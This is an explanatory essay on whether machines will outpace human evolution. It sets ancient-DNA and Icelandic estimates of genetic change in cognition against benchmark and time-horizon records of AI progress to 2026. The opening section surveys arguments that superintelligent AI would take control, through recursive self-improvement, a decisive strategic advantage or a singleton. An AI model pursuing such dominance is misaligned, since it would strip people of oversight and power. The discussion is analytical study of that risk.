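# Machine progress, human evolution and the balance of power between people and superintelligent AI

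## The argument that machines improve faster than people evolve

The argument that machines improve faster than people evolve compares the speed of human evolution with the speed at which engineers can improve artificial intelligence (AI). The inherited part of human thinking changes through natural selection, in which carriers of some heritable traits leave more offspring than others, and those traits become more common over many generations. Engineers can redesign a machine in months. If both speeds hold for long enough, machines that start far behind people will end up far ahead of them. Writers who make the argument usually add that whoever is far ahead will also be in charge.

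Machines could be "ahead" of people in several senses. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is neither, because it can only play chess. Not everyone uses these terms so strictly. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) uses "super-intelligence" for anything above the human level and reserves "hyper-intelligent" for machines that people could no longer comprehend.

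### From Butler to Hawking

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter of June 1863 to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, the English writer Samuel Butler compared the lever, which he considered the ancestor of all machinery, with the engines of the Great Eastern, the largest steamship of the day. He argued that animals and plants had advanced far more slowly than machines. People choose which machines to keep and copy, and he thought their choices took effect faster than natural selection, though less surely. The letter is partly a joke (a footnote treats the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ), but Butler clearly concluded that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world" and that only the date was uncertain. People would then live with machines much as horses and dogs live with people. Butler thought people might be quite comfortable, because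 machines would need them for feeding, repairs and breeding. But machines might one day reproduce by themselves, and people were keen to bring this about.

Nine years later, Butler made the argument sharper in *The Book of the Machines*, a chapter of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he attributed it to an imaginary scholar. The scholar supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years and compares that span with the progress machines have made in the last thousand. He fears the speed at which machines are turning into something else, rather than any existing machine, and he sees no prospect of a matching advance in human powers.

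Butler left it vague how machines would keep improving once they had caught up with people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) supplied a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers call this process recursive self-improvement. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Butler, who also expected machines to overtake people, had ended his letter with a call to destroy every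 machine, but Good held that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent one early.

Like Good, the mathematician Alan Turing expected machines to overtake people quickly. He argued in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect machines to take control. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes him in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk.

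The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge linked the intelligence explosion to evolution in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that animals solve new problems hardly faster than natural selection does, because each solution has to be tried out in the real world. Humans can run the trial in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such trials much faster still would open a gap between itself and people like the one between people and the lower animals. Vinge called this event the Singularity and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

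Many people know the argument from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who made it in December 2014. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he was answering a question about his new speech software, which used a simple form of AI. Hawking said that full AI would redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", could not compete. In the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, he said that genetic engineering might improve people but would take about 18 years to show a benefit, while computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate, speed and memory would double twelve times, growing by a factor of about 4,000, while one improved child grew up. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that he also expected full AI, within a few decades, but believed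 that people would stay in charge of it for "a decently long time".

### The premises

None of these writers laid the argument out step by step. In order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Human cognition changes genetically only over many generations.
2. Developers can redesign machines in months.
3. Nothing stops machines at the human level.
4. People have no other way to keep pace.
5. Greater cognitive ability brings power.
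6. So people lose their power over events.

The gap in speed (premises 1 and 2) is the part of the argument that researchers can measure. For human minds, geneticists use ancient DNA to compare people who lived thousands of years apart and estimate how fast gene variants associated with cognitive traits became more or less common. For machines, the evidence is the record of AI progress up to the end of 2026. Comparing the two results is harder than it looks from Hawking's figures. A computer with twice the memory is not twice as intelligent, and there is no agreed way to convert between a shift in a human population and a rise in an AI system's test scores.

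Speed alone does not get machines past people either, because a machine could improve quickly and then get stuck at the human level. The argument therefore needs premise 3, which Good (1962) supported with a case from evolution in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Good pointed out that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million passed in human form. The hard part should therefore be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The equivalent of a human baby would then cost many times more, but a baby Newton, or something better, would add only a small percentage to that cost. On this view, the human level is an unremarkable point on a long scale, and engineers have no reason to get stuck there in particular.

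Good considered that a brain with too many neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as very large firms and countries can. Machines might then translate languages and write poetry at great speed without ever reaching the standard of gifted people. He bet against such a ceiling, but he also guessed 1978 as the date for the whole development, so his confidence deserves somewhat less weight. Vinge described another way progress could stall. A minority at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed. If they were right, the computers of the time fell short of a brain by a factor of as much as ten billion, and hardware progress would level off before anything "woke up". Hutter, following the philosopher David Chalmers, lists more general obstacles: intelligence itself may have limits, each improvement may bring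 less than the one before, or designers may reach a point from which no small change helps. AI has already passed the best people in some fields, which counts against a ceiling at the human level, at least in those fields. The philosopher Toby Ord has built a mathematical model of whether returns diminish fast enough to stop self-improvement.

The premise that people have no other way to keep pace has had an opponent since 1865, and the opponent was Butler himself. In *Lucubratio Ebria*, an article for the same Christchurch newspaper, he called it a mistake to treat machines as separate beings that might triumph over mankind. Machines are extra limbs. A man's memory "goes in a pocket-book", an umbrella is an organ for wet weather, and a railway train is a giant's foot that five hundred people can own at once. Without such limbs, Butler thought, people would have advanced no faster than other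 animals do. Human genes barely enter into it: what changes from century to century is the equipment into which each person is born. So a comparison between machines and unaided human brains leaves out how people have been keeping up all along. (He added that the rich have far more of these limbs than the poor, and are in that sense more highly organised creatures.)

This is a good reply as long as a person directs the limb, as when a pocket-book stores an appointment and its owner decides whether to go. It is weaker for machines that make the decisions. Hutter argues that a brain with a computer attached might well become vastly more capable, but that all the growth would be in the artificial part, until the biological part was superfluous. Vinge was more hopeful about the early stages. He thought that amplifying human intelligence through networks and better interfaces was probably an easier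 way to reach superhuman ability than pure AI, because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He proposed letting teams of humans and computers into chess tournaments to see how good they could get. He was less sure that amplification was safe, since it might produce an enhanced elite with all of humanity's inherited taste for deadly competition. Good wrote that if machines hit a ceiling, the main hope for explosive progress would lie in "specially bred men and women", who might then find a way through it. Two current practices, Go players training with AI programs and parents choosing among embryos by their genes, give the premise a concrete test.

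Premise 5 moves the argument from ability to power, usually by analogy with animals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Vinge had made a similar point against Good, arguing that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The analogy has some force, but gorillas did not build humans, could not inspect them while building them, and never had anything humans needed to survive. Butler saw that last difference in 1863, when he wrote that if mankind vanished, the machines of his day would be as badly off as people would be without their animals, or worse. Power also depends on weapons, factories, allies and numbers, which a cleverer party may lack at first. The United States' monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 is a real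 case of one party having a huge technical lead. For relations between people and AI there is only theory so far, including the philosopher Simon Goldstein's model of when the two sides would bargain and when they would fight.

### Three separate conclusions

The argument's premises support the conclusion that machines will overtake people if development continues. People who accept the argument often also conclude that nobody can prevent this and that one party must end up with all the power. The premises don't support either of those conclusions, because they don't address whether people could stop development or how many parties would end up with advanced AI.

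The case for inevitability needs a premise about competition, which Vinge supplied. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. Progress would continue, he thought, even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. Butler had earlier called for the immediate destruction of all machines, and said that if people found this impossible, they had proved that their servitude had already begun. But a society that cannot give up machinery in general may still be able to give up one kind of it, and by 1872 the scholar in *The Book of the Machines* wanted people to check the machines' progress "while we can still check it". Hutter takes a middle position. He calls resisting technology and market forces "very difficult (but not impossible)", and expects that if anything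 stops an intelligence explosion, it will be people not wanting one. The AI company Mechanize has published an essay arguing for inevitability, and a proposal called AI 2040 Plan A sets out how governments might delay superintelligence.

The belief that one party must end up with everything involves two concepts, a decisive strategic advantage and a singleton. Bostrom uses the first term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the top. A state could have a decisive strategic advantage and choose not to use it to create a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart as examples of singletons. One could also form without conquest if all advanced cultures converged on the same values. Bostrom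 thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have been merging into larger units since the time of hunter-gatherer bands. The opposite condition is a balance of power, in which no party can impose its will on the others without unacceptable losses.

Some writers have described how AI alone could lead to a single world power. In a 1966 passage that Muehlhauser reprints, Cade describes nations choosing between handing their government over to machines and being dominated by nations that have done so, until one central authority rules the Earth. Good imagined a friendlier route, in which the first American and Russian machines connect by satellite and decide to merge. He wanted the merged machine to be under United Nations control.

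The claim that progress is inevitable is in some tension with the claim that a single winner will emerge. Vinge thinks nobody can stop because many rivals are pressing forward, each afraid that another will get there first. But if the rivals are close together, none has much of a lead, and a single winner emerges only if the last stretch of progress is so fast that the others cannot make up a few months' head start.

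## How fast natural selection has changed human cognition: evidence from ancient DNA

Butler and Hawking assumed that human minds evolve slowly. To test this properly, geneticists needed DNA from thousands of people who died long ago, and for years they had too little. In *Humans Haven’t Stopped Evolving*, Brouillette (2026) describes a common view among scientists that civilisation had more or less freed people from natural selection. Up to 2024, no single study of ancient DNA had found more than 21 places in the genome with clear signs of selection.

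*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, published in Nature in April 2026, raised the number to 479. Akbari, Perry and colleagues analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people who lived in Europe and parts of the Middle East over the past 18,000 years, together with 6,438 modern people. The senior author was David Reich, whose laboratory at Harvard spent seven years building the collection. Selection turned out to be much more common than most geneticists believed, which at first seems to count against the view that evolution is too slow to matter. Whether it is fast enough to affect the argument about machines depends on the rates.

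### Separating selection from migration

People's DNA differs at millions of places, and geneticists call the alternative versions at one place alleles, or variants. A variant can become more common through natural selection, by chance, or because newcomers bring it. In Brouillette's example, brown eyes might become more common in a region because they help people survive or because many brown-eyed families moved in.

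To tell these apart, Akbari and colleagues fitted an equation to each of 9.7 million variants:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + s·t + g

Here p is the frequency of the variant in the population where a given person lived, α is a constant related to the variant's frequency today, t is the date at which the person lived, in units of two generations, and s is the selection coefficient. An s of 1% means roughly that people with two copies of the variant leave 1% more offspring than people with none. At that strength, a variant would rise from a frequency of 10% to about 38% in ten thousand years. The typical s among the variants that passed the test was 0.86%.

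The last term, g, removes the effects of migration and shared ancestry, using a measure of how similar each person's DNA was to everyone else's. People descended from the same migration resemble each other across the whole genome, so they will probably also resemble each other at the variant being tested, and g absorbs that resemblance. A variant counted as selected only if its frequency moved in a consistent direction over many times and places, by more than ancestry could explain. The team estimates that such directional selection accounts for only about 2% of all changes in variant frequency over the period.

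The equation treats s as constant. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks points out that the test will therefore probably miss variants for which selection changed strength or direction. Akbari and colleagues found such a case. A variant that greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis rose in frequency from almost zero to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, and has since fallen to about 3%. A single trend line through the whole period fits that history badly. Any average over ten thousand years may likewise conceal shorter periods of much faster change.

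### The score for intelligence tests

No common gene variant does much on its own to a person's result on an intelligence test, so researchers add up many small effects. They begin with a genome-wide association study, in which they collect DNA and test results from a very large number of living people and estimate, variant by variant, how much higher or lower the carriers score on average. A polygenic score is the sum

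score = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + w₃G₃ + …

where each G is the number of copies of a variant that a person has (0, 1 or 2) and each w is the effect estimated for that variant. If the weights are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, someone with two copies of the first variant, one of the second and none of the third has a score of 0.5. Real scores can include hundreds of thousands of variants.

Once the weights exist, anyone can compute the score for a skeleton. Akbari and colleagues did this with the weights from 563 association studies and tested whether the average score changed over time by more than ancestry and chance would explain. The correction for ancestry made a big difference. The score for height appeared to have changed enormously before the correction, with a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹ that chance alone would produce such a trend, but showed no significant trend afterward.

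After the correction, the score that today predicts results on intelligence tests did show a trend, rising by 0.74 ± 0.12 standard deviations in ten thousand years. The standard deviation is that of the score among the modern people in the sample, and 0.12 is the standard error, so the data are compatible with a rise of about 0.5 to 1.0. By this trend, the average score ten thousand years ago would be at about the 23rd percentile today. Most of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago, and the trend has since approached zero. The related scores for years of schooling and household income also rose, by 0.63 and 1.12 standard deviations respectively.

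The team also checked whether the rise could be a leftover effect of migration. They tested the schooling score most closely because the association studies for schooling are the largest. The trend remained when they recalculated the score with effects measured in East Asian people, whose ancestry patterns are unrelated to ancient migrations into Europe. They also used effects measured within families, where differences in ancestry cannot distort the result, but the evidence from this check was weaker. The trend passed the usual 5% threshold on all three of the team's tests but would not have survived a correction for the number of traits examined. The rise in the schooling score is therefore probably real, and the case for the intelligence score, which overlaps with it, is good but less direct.

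It is much harder to say what selection was favouring. For most of the period, people had no intelligence tests, schools or modern household incomes, so the variants must have affected something else that helped them survive or have children. Akbari and colleagues tried to identify it by splitting the schooling score into a part related to cognitive skills and a part related to everything else that keeps people in education, such as motivation. Both parts rose, by amounts that did not differ significantly. The score for brain volume showed no trend, although the genetics of brain volume and schooling overlap somewhat.

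Correlated traits also make it hard to tell which trait selection acted on. Many of the variants associated with higher scores for intelligence, schooling and income are also associated with less body fat and lower risk factors for type 2 diabetes, and the scores for body fat and waist size fell over the same period. Selection may have acted on metabolism and changed the other scores as a side effect, or the reverse, or it may have acted on a third trait that nobody has measured. *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, a summary by the Broad Institute, one of the institutes behind the study, states that the results do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter.

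No one can use the study to rank populations, because it measures change over time in one part of the world and its scores are unreliable when applied to other populations. The argument about machines depends only on the rate of change. Hawks notes that members of the same team have since applied the method to 1,800 ancient genomes from eastern Eurasia and found a similar pattern of recent selection.

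### From ten thousand years to one generation

A human generation, the average time from a parent's birth to a child's, is about 28 years. Ten thousand years therefore contain about 357 generations, and a rise of 0.74 standard deviations works out at

0.74 / 357 ≈ 0.002 standard deviations of the score per generation.

Akbari and colleagues assume 29 years per generation, which makes no difference at this precision. Even if the whole rise took place in the first eight thousand years, the rate during that time was below 0.003.

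Multiplying a change in the score by 15 does not convert it to IQ points, because a standard deviation of the score is not a standard deviation of the trait. A polygenic score includes only the genetic influence that association studies have detected, and genes are only part of what shapes the trait. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017), for example, a score for schooling explained 3.74% of the variance in schooling among 46,079 Icelanders. The correlation is the square root of that, about 0.19, so people one standard deviation higher on the score had on average only about eight months more education.

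The score could instead understate the full genetic change if the variants missing from it moved in the same direction as those in it.

A given difference in score also doesn't always correspond to the same difference in the trait. Association studies measure the effects of genes in a particular society. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that culture can mask, unmask or even reverse the effect of a gene, so an effect found in one society at one time may not hold elsewhere. For instance, if a school teaches every child to read by a method that works for everyone, variants that used to make reading easier may stop mattering much. The relation can change even during childhood. Dolan (2026), in *The link between genes and kids' IQ shifts as they grow up*, reports on a study of thousands of British children in which the link between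 education-related variants and test scores grew stronger between the ages of 4 and 16. Nobody knows how scores related to traits in Bronze Age farmers. Hawks adds that a variant in a score is often only a marker for an unknown variant nearby on the chromosome that causes the effect, and the two may not have been inherited together in ancient populations.

### The breeder's equation

The ancient DNA gives an average rate for one stretch of history, and selection could in principle go faster. To find out how much faster, one can use a formula from animal and plant breeding:

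R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the gap between the average of the people who become parents and the average of their whole generation. Each parent counts once for every child. If a generation averages 100 IQ points and the parents among them average 101, weighted this way, S is 1 point. The heritability, h², is the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic effects that add up and pass from parent to child. R is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next. The formula assumes that the environment stays the same.

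The formula includes heritability because parents pass on only their genes. Some parents score above average because they had good teachers or were lucky on the day of the test, and their children do not inherit those advantages.

Suppose S is 1 IQ point in every generation and h² is 0.5. Then R is half a point per generation. Raising the average by 15 points, one standard deviation on an IQ test, would take 15 / 0.5 = 30 generations, or 30 × 28 = 840 years. This is strong selection by the standard of the ancient record, and it would have to continue in the same direction from the Middle Ages to the present. The result isn't very sensitive to heritability. The same change would take 1,400 years if h² were 0.3, and 420 years if test results were perfectly heritable, which is unrealistic.

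### Iceland since 1910

In the Icelandic study, selection on the schooling score ran in the opposite direction. Kong and colleagues worked at deCODE genetics, a Reykjavik company that holds DNA from much of the country's population and a nearly complete genealogy of people born in Iceland after 1910. They built their score from association studies on 278,948 people outside Iceland so that the Icelandic data could not influence the weights.

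The team estimated the trend in two ways. The direct way was to plot the average score of 129,808 Icelanders against their year of birth, from 1910 to 1990. The average fell by 0.018 standard deviations per decade. That figure overstates the decline, because the team collected most of its samples after 1998, when many people from the early cohorts had already died, and people with higher scores tend to live longer. The survivors therefore had a higher average score than their whole cohort would have had. Among people born from 1940 onwards, for whom this bias is small, the fall was 0.012 standard deviations per decade.

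The other method started from family size, for 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975. Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children, against an average of 2.84, and men had 0.054 fewer, against an average of 2.73. The breeder's equation turns these differences into a rate. The selection differential is −0.084 / 2.84 ≈ −0.030 standard deviations for mothers and −0.054 / 2.73 ≈ −0.020 for fathers, or about −0.025 on average. A polygenic score is calculated entirely from genes, and a child's expected score is the average of its parents' scores, so the heritability is 1 and the response equals the differential. With a generation of just under 29 years, this comes to almost −0.009 per decade. People with higher scores also have their children later, which slows their contribution to the next generations, and Kong and colleagues get −0.010 when they include this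 effect. The two methods agree within the margin of error.

Later parenthood explains most of the effect. If one leaves out children born to mothers of 21 or younger and fathers of 22 or younger, the link between the score and family size disappears. Even among women who left school as soon as the law allowed, those with higher scores had fewer children, so long years at university are not the whole explanation. Kong and colleagues suggest that the score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and put off rewards.

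Kong and colleagues also had IQ results for 1,577 people, among whom one standard deviation of the score corresponded to 3.8 IQ points. The fall in the score therefore corresponds to a loss of 0.038 IQ points per decade. Since the score captures only a fraction of the genes involved, they also estimated the fall for a complete score. If a complete score explained 30% of the differences in schooling instead of 3.74%, it would have fallen 2.8 times as many standard deviations per decade, and each standard deviation would have corresponded to 2.8 times as many IQ points. Together, these adjustments give a fall of 0.30 IQ points per decade. This extrapolation assumes that the undetected variants affect family size and IQ in the same way as the detected ones. They checked part of the method by computing a weaker version of their score, and the rate of decline changed by the factor they expected.

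There is no sign that Icelanders became worse at anything. ZME Science quotes Kari Stefansson, who designed the study with Kong, as saying that education levels had been rising for decades despite the selection. IQ scores elsewhere rose by about 3 points per decade in the middle of the twentieth century, ten times the largest estimate of the genetic decline. Most researchers attribute that rise to schooling and other environmental changes.

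The two DNA studies fit together better than their opposite signs suggest. Kong and colleagues expected that the variants they studied must have been favoured at some point in the human past, and the ancient DNA bears this out. They also stressed that both the size and the direction of the effect depend on social conditions. Akbari and colleagues in turn cite Iceland as evidence that the selection pressure has changed. The modern pace is striking. A fall of 0.010 per decade is about 16 times as fast as the average rise of the schooling score in the ancient data, and would cancel ten thousand years of that rise in roughly six centuries. (The two teams used different weights, so this comparison is only rough.)

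### How wrong the numbers could be

These studies support the premise that human cognition changes genetically only over many generations. They also give some idea of how wrong the estimates would have to be for the premise to fail. The table shows how long a 15-point change in average IQ would take under five assumptions. The first row shows what would follow from the mistake described above, counting a standard deviation of the score as a full 15 IQ points. It is not an estimate of how ancient people thought.

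| Assumption | IQ points per generation | Time for 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient trend, one score unit counted as 15 IQ points | 0.03 | about 13,500 years |
| Icelandic trend, detected variants only (downward) | 0.11 | about 3,900 years |
| S = 1 point, h² = 0.5 | 0.5 | 840 years |
| Icelandic trend, extrapolated to all variants (downward) | 0.84 | about 500 years |
| Only the upper half by IQ has children, h² = 0.5 | 6 | about 70 years |

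If keeping up with machines required a gain of 15 points in a decade (which may not be nearly enough), the ancient rate in the first row would have to be too low by a factor of about 1,350 for natural selection to keep pace. Errors in the polygenic scores could plausibly account for a factor of two or three, perhaps even ten, and the premise would still hold. A more serious worry is that the ten-thousand-year average hides faster spells, since Iceland shows that they happen. But even the highest Icelandic figure is too slow by a factor of 50, and it represents a decline.

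Only the last row comes close to a human lifetime. The upper half of the population averages 12 IQ points above the mean, so S is 12 and R is 6. To achieve this, a state would have to prevent half of its people from having children in each of three generations. Even then, the first children born under the policy would take about twenty years to grow up, and their average IQ would be 6 points higher. Choosing among embryos could produce a larger selection differential without that kind of coercion, but those children would take just as long to grow up.

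## How fast AI systems have improved: the record to the end of 2026

The studies of ancient and Icelandic DNA cover human evolution. To measure machine progress, researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The best systems often go from near zero to near full marks in two or three years, after which the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. No single test can track AI progress over a long period, so researchers either combine many benchmarks or measure task difficulty in hours of human work.

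### One index from many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI joins benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper of December 2025 by Ho and colleagues. It rests on item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who sat different tests. An S-shaped curve predicts how a model will score on a benchmark:

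expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. It scores 88% if a(C − D) is 2 and 12% if a(C − D) is −2. Epoch chooses the values of C, D and a that together best fit all the known scores. The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that no model has to be tested on every benchmark. If an old model was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model on the medium one and a hard one, the medium benchmark puts both models on the same scale.

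The size of a point is a convention, like the size of a degree on a thermometer. Each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, so equal differences in score are meaningful. But the scale has no true zero, so a model at 174 is not 9% more capable than a model at 160.

In September 2026 Epoch calculated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, took the lead in June 2026 with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro from its rival OpenAI. By November 11 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. That pace is faster, at 13 points in five months or about 31 a year, but two scores are too few to establish a trend, and a new record is by definition an unusually good result.

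There is also some doubt about what the recent jump means. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the slope of the index roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's slope doubled only in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, by about the same amount, and Anthropic's rise may be the same advance, made later.

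### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures difficulty in human time. Its staff collect software tasks, have skilled people do them, and record how long they take. They then let AI models try the same tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next step, which is to fit a curve for each model that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One can write it as

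probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b is how quickly the model's success falls off on longer tasks, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work. The AI itself may finish much sooner, or run for longer. Higher reliability means shorter tasks: if b is 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of 3 hours.

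The first four rows of the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by METR researcher Cotra (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
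| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The growth rate depends on the starting year. METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17, respectively.

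The intervals in the last rows are wide because by early 2026 the models could do most of the tasks, and few long ones remained to distinguish between them. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how much errors in the human times matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one worker and another would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models alike leaves the growth rate unchanged.

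Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 came from crossing this easier range. The growth since then did not, and it has been at least as fast.

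In November 2026 METR released a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues discuss this version in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

### Mathematics

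FrontierMath is a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* records a rise in the best score from 2% to 40.7% over 2025. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

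Percentage scores are misleading near the top and bottom of such a test, where the S-shaped curve is nearly flat. The logarithm of the odds is a better guide because, in the formula above, it rises in a straight line with capability. It rose by about 3.5 in the twelve months of 2025 and by about 3.1 in the first nine months of 2026. Progress was therefore somewhat faster in 2026 than in 2025, which was already a fast year.

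The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, allows a direct comparison with people. At the 2025 olympiad, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). In July 2026 the news agency AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had scored 100%. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, counted seven perfect scores among the 666 human contestants.

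Unlike contest problems, research problems have no known answers. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one such problem, from the famous list of Millennium Prize problems drawn up in 2000. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

### Compute, algorithms and money

Developers can improve a model by spending money on more computation (compute) to train it, or on finding algorithms and data that get more out of the same compute. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Ben Cottier and colleagues found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If both rates applied over the same period, higher spending accounted for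 a little over half of the growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, and cheaper computation for most of the rest.

Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability to about a sixth of the previous year's amount. Together with the growth in compute, that gives leading models the equivalent of 24 to 30 times as much compute each year, with roughly half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) coming from each source.

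Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes a larger share of the progress to algorithms. He published some of the company's internal measurements in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and wrote that algorithmic progress had come to dominate the growth in capabilities. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the measurements in detail. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added in a post on X that the company had trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and that people often overestimate the figure. Compute is perhaps still the most important resource, because researchers need huge amounts of it to test ideas and generate training data. A shortage of chips would therefore slow algorithmic progress too.

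The sixfold figure could be well off. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran small experiments that combined the public training recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the whole period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it 44 times as efficient in six years, which is less than a twofold gain a year. But these experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. A developer needs both the algorithms and the compute to get such gains, so they can't be credited wholly to either. Patel and Han's experiments also left out everything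 after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

That second stage has mattered a lot. In reinforcement learning, developers give a model problems and reward the attempts that succeed. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before this stage begins. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, 0.904, and that o3's was barely lower at 0.902, yet the three models scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. (These scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to the online note *Epoch AI*.) About 22 points of progress therefore came after pretraining, which had hardly changed.

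Pretraining has since sped up as well. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The capabilities index shows no speed-up of that size, so how much AI progress has accelerated depends heavily on the measure. AI may be causing part of the acceleration. AP (2026) reports that an outside analysis found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

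### Comparing machines and people without a common scale

Index points do not convert into IQ points, because IQ compares a person with other people of the same age, while the index compares models with one another on tasks that AI researchers happened to choose.

One way to avoid the problem is to measure how long machines took to get from the level of a beginner to the level of the best human in a given field, which requires only dates.

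Chess programs took about forty years to reach world-champion level. In the late 1950s they could play complete games, but badly. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but the strongest programs of 1968 were still well below master level, as The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) records. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

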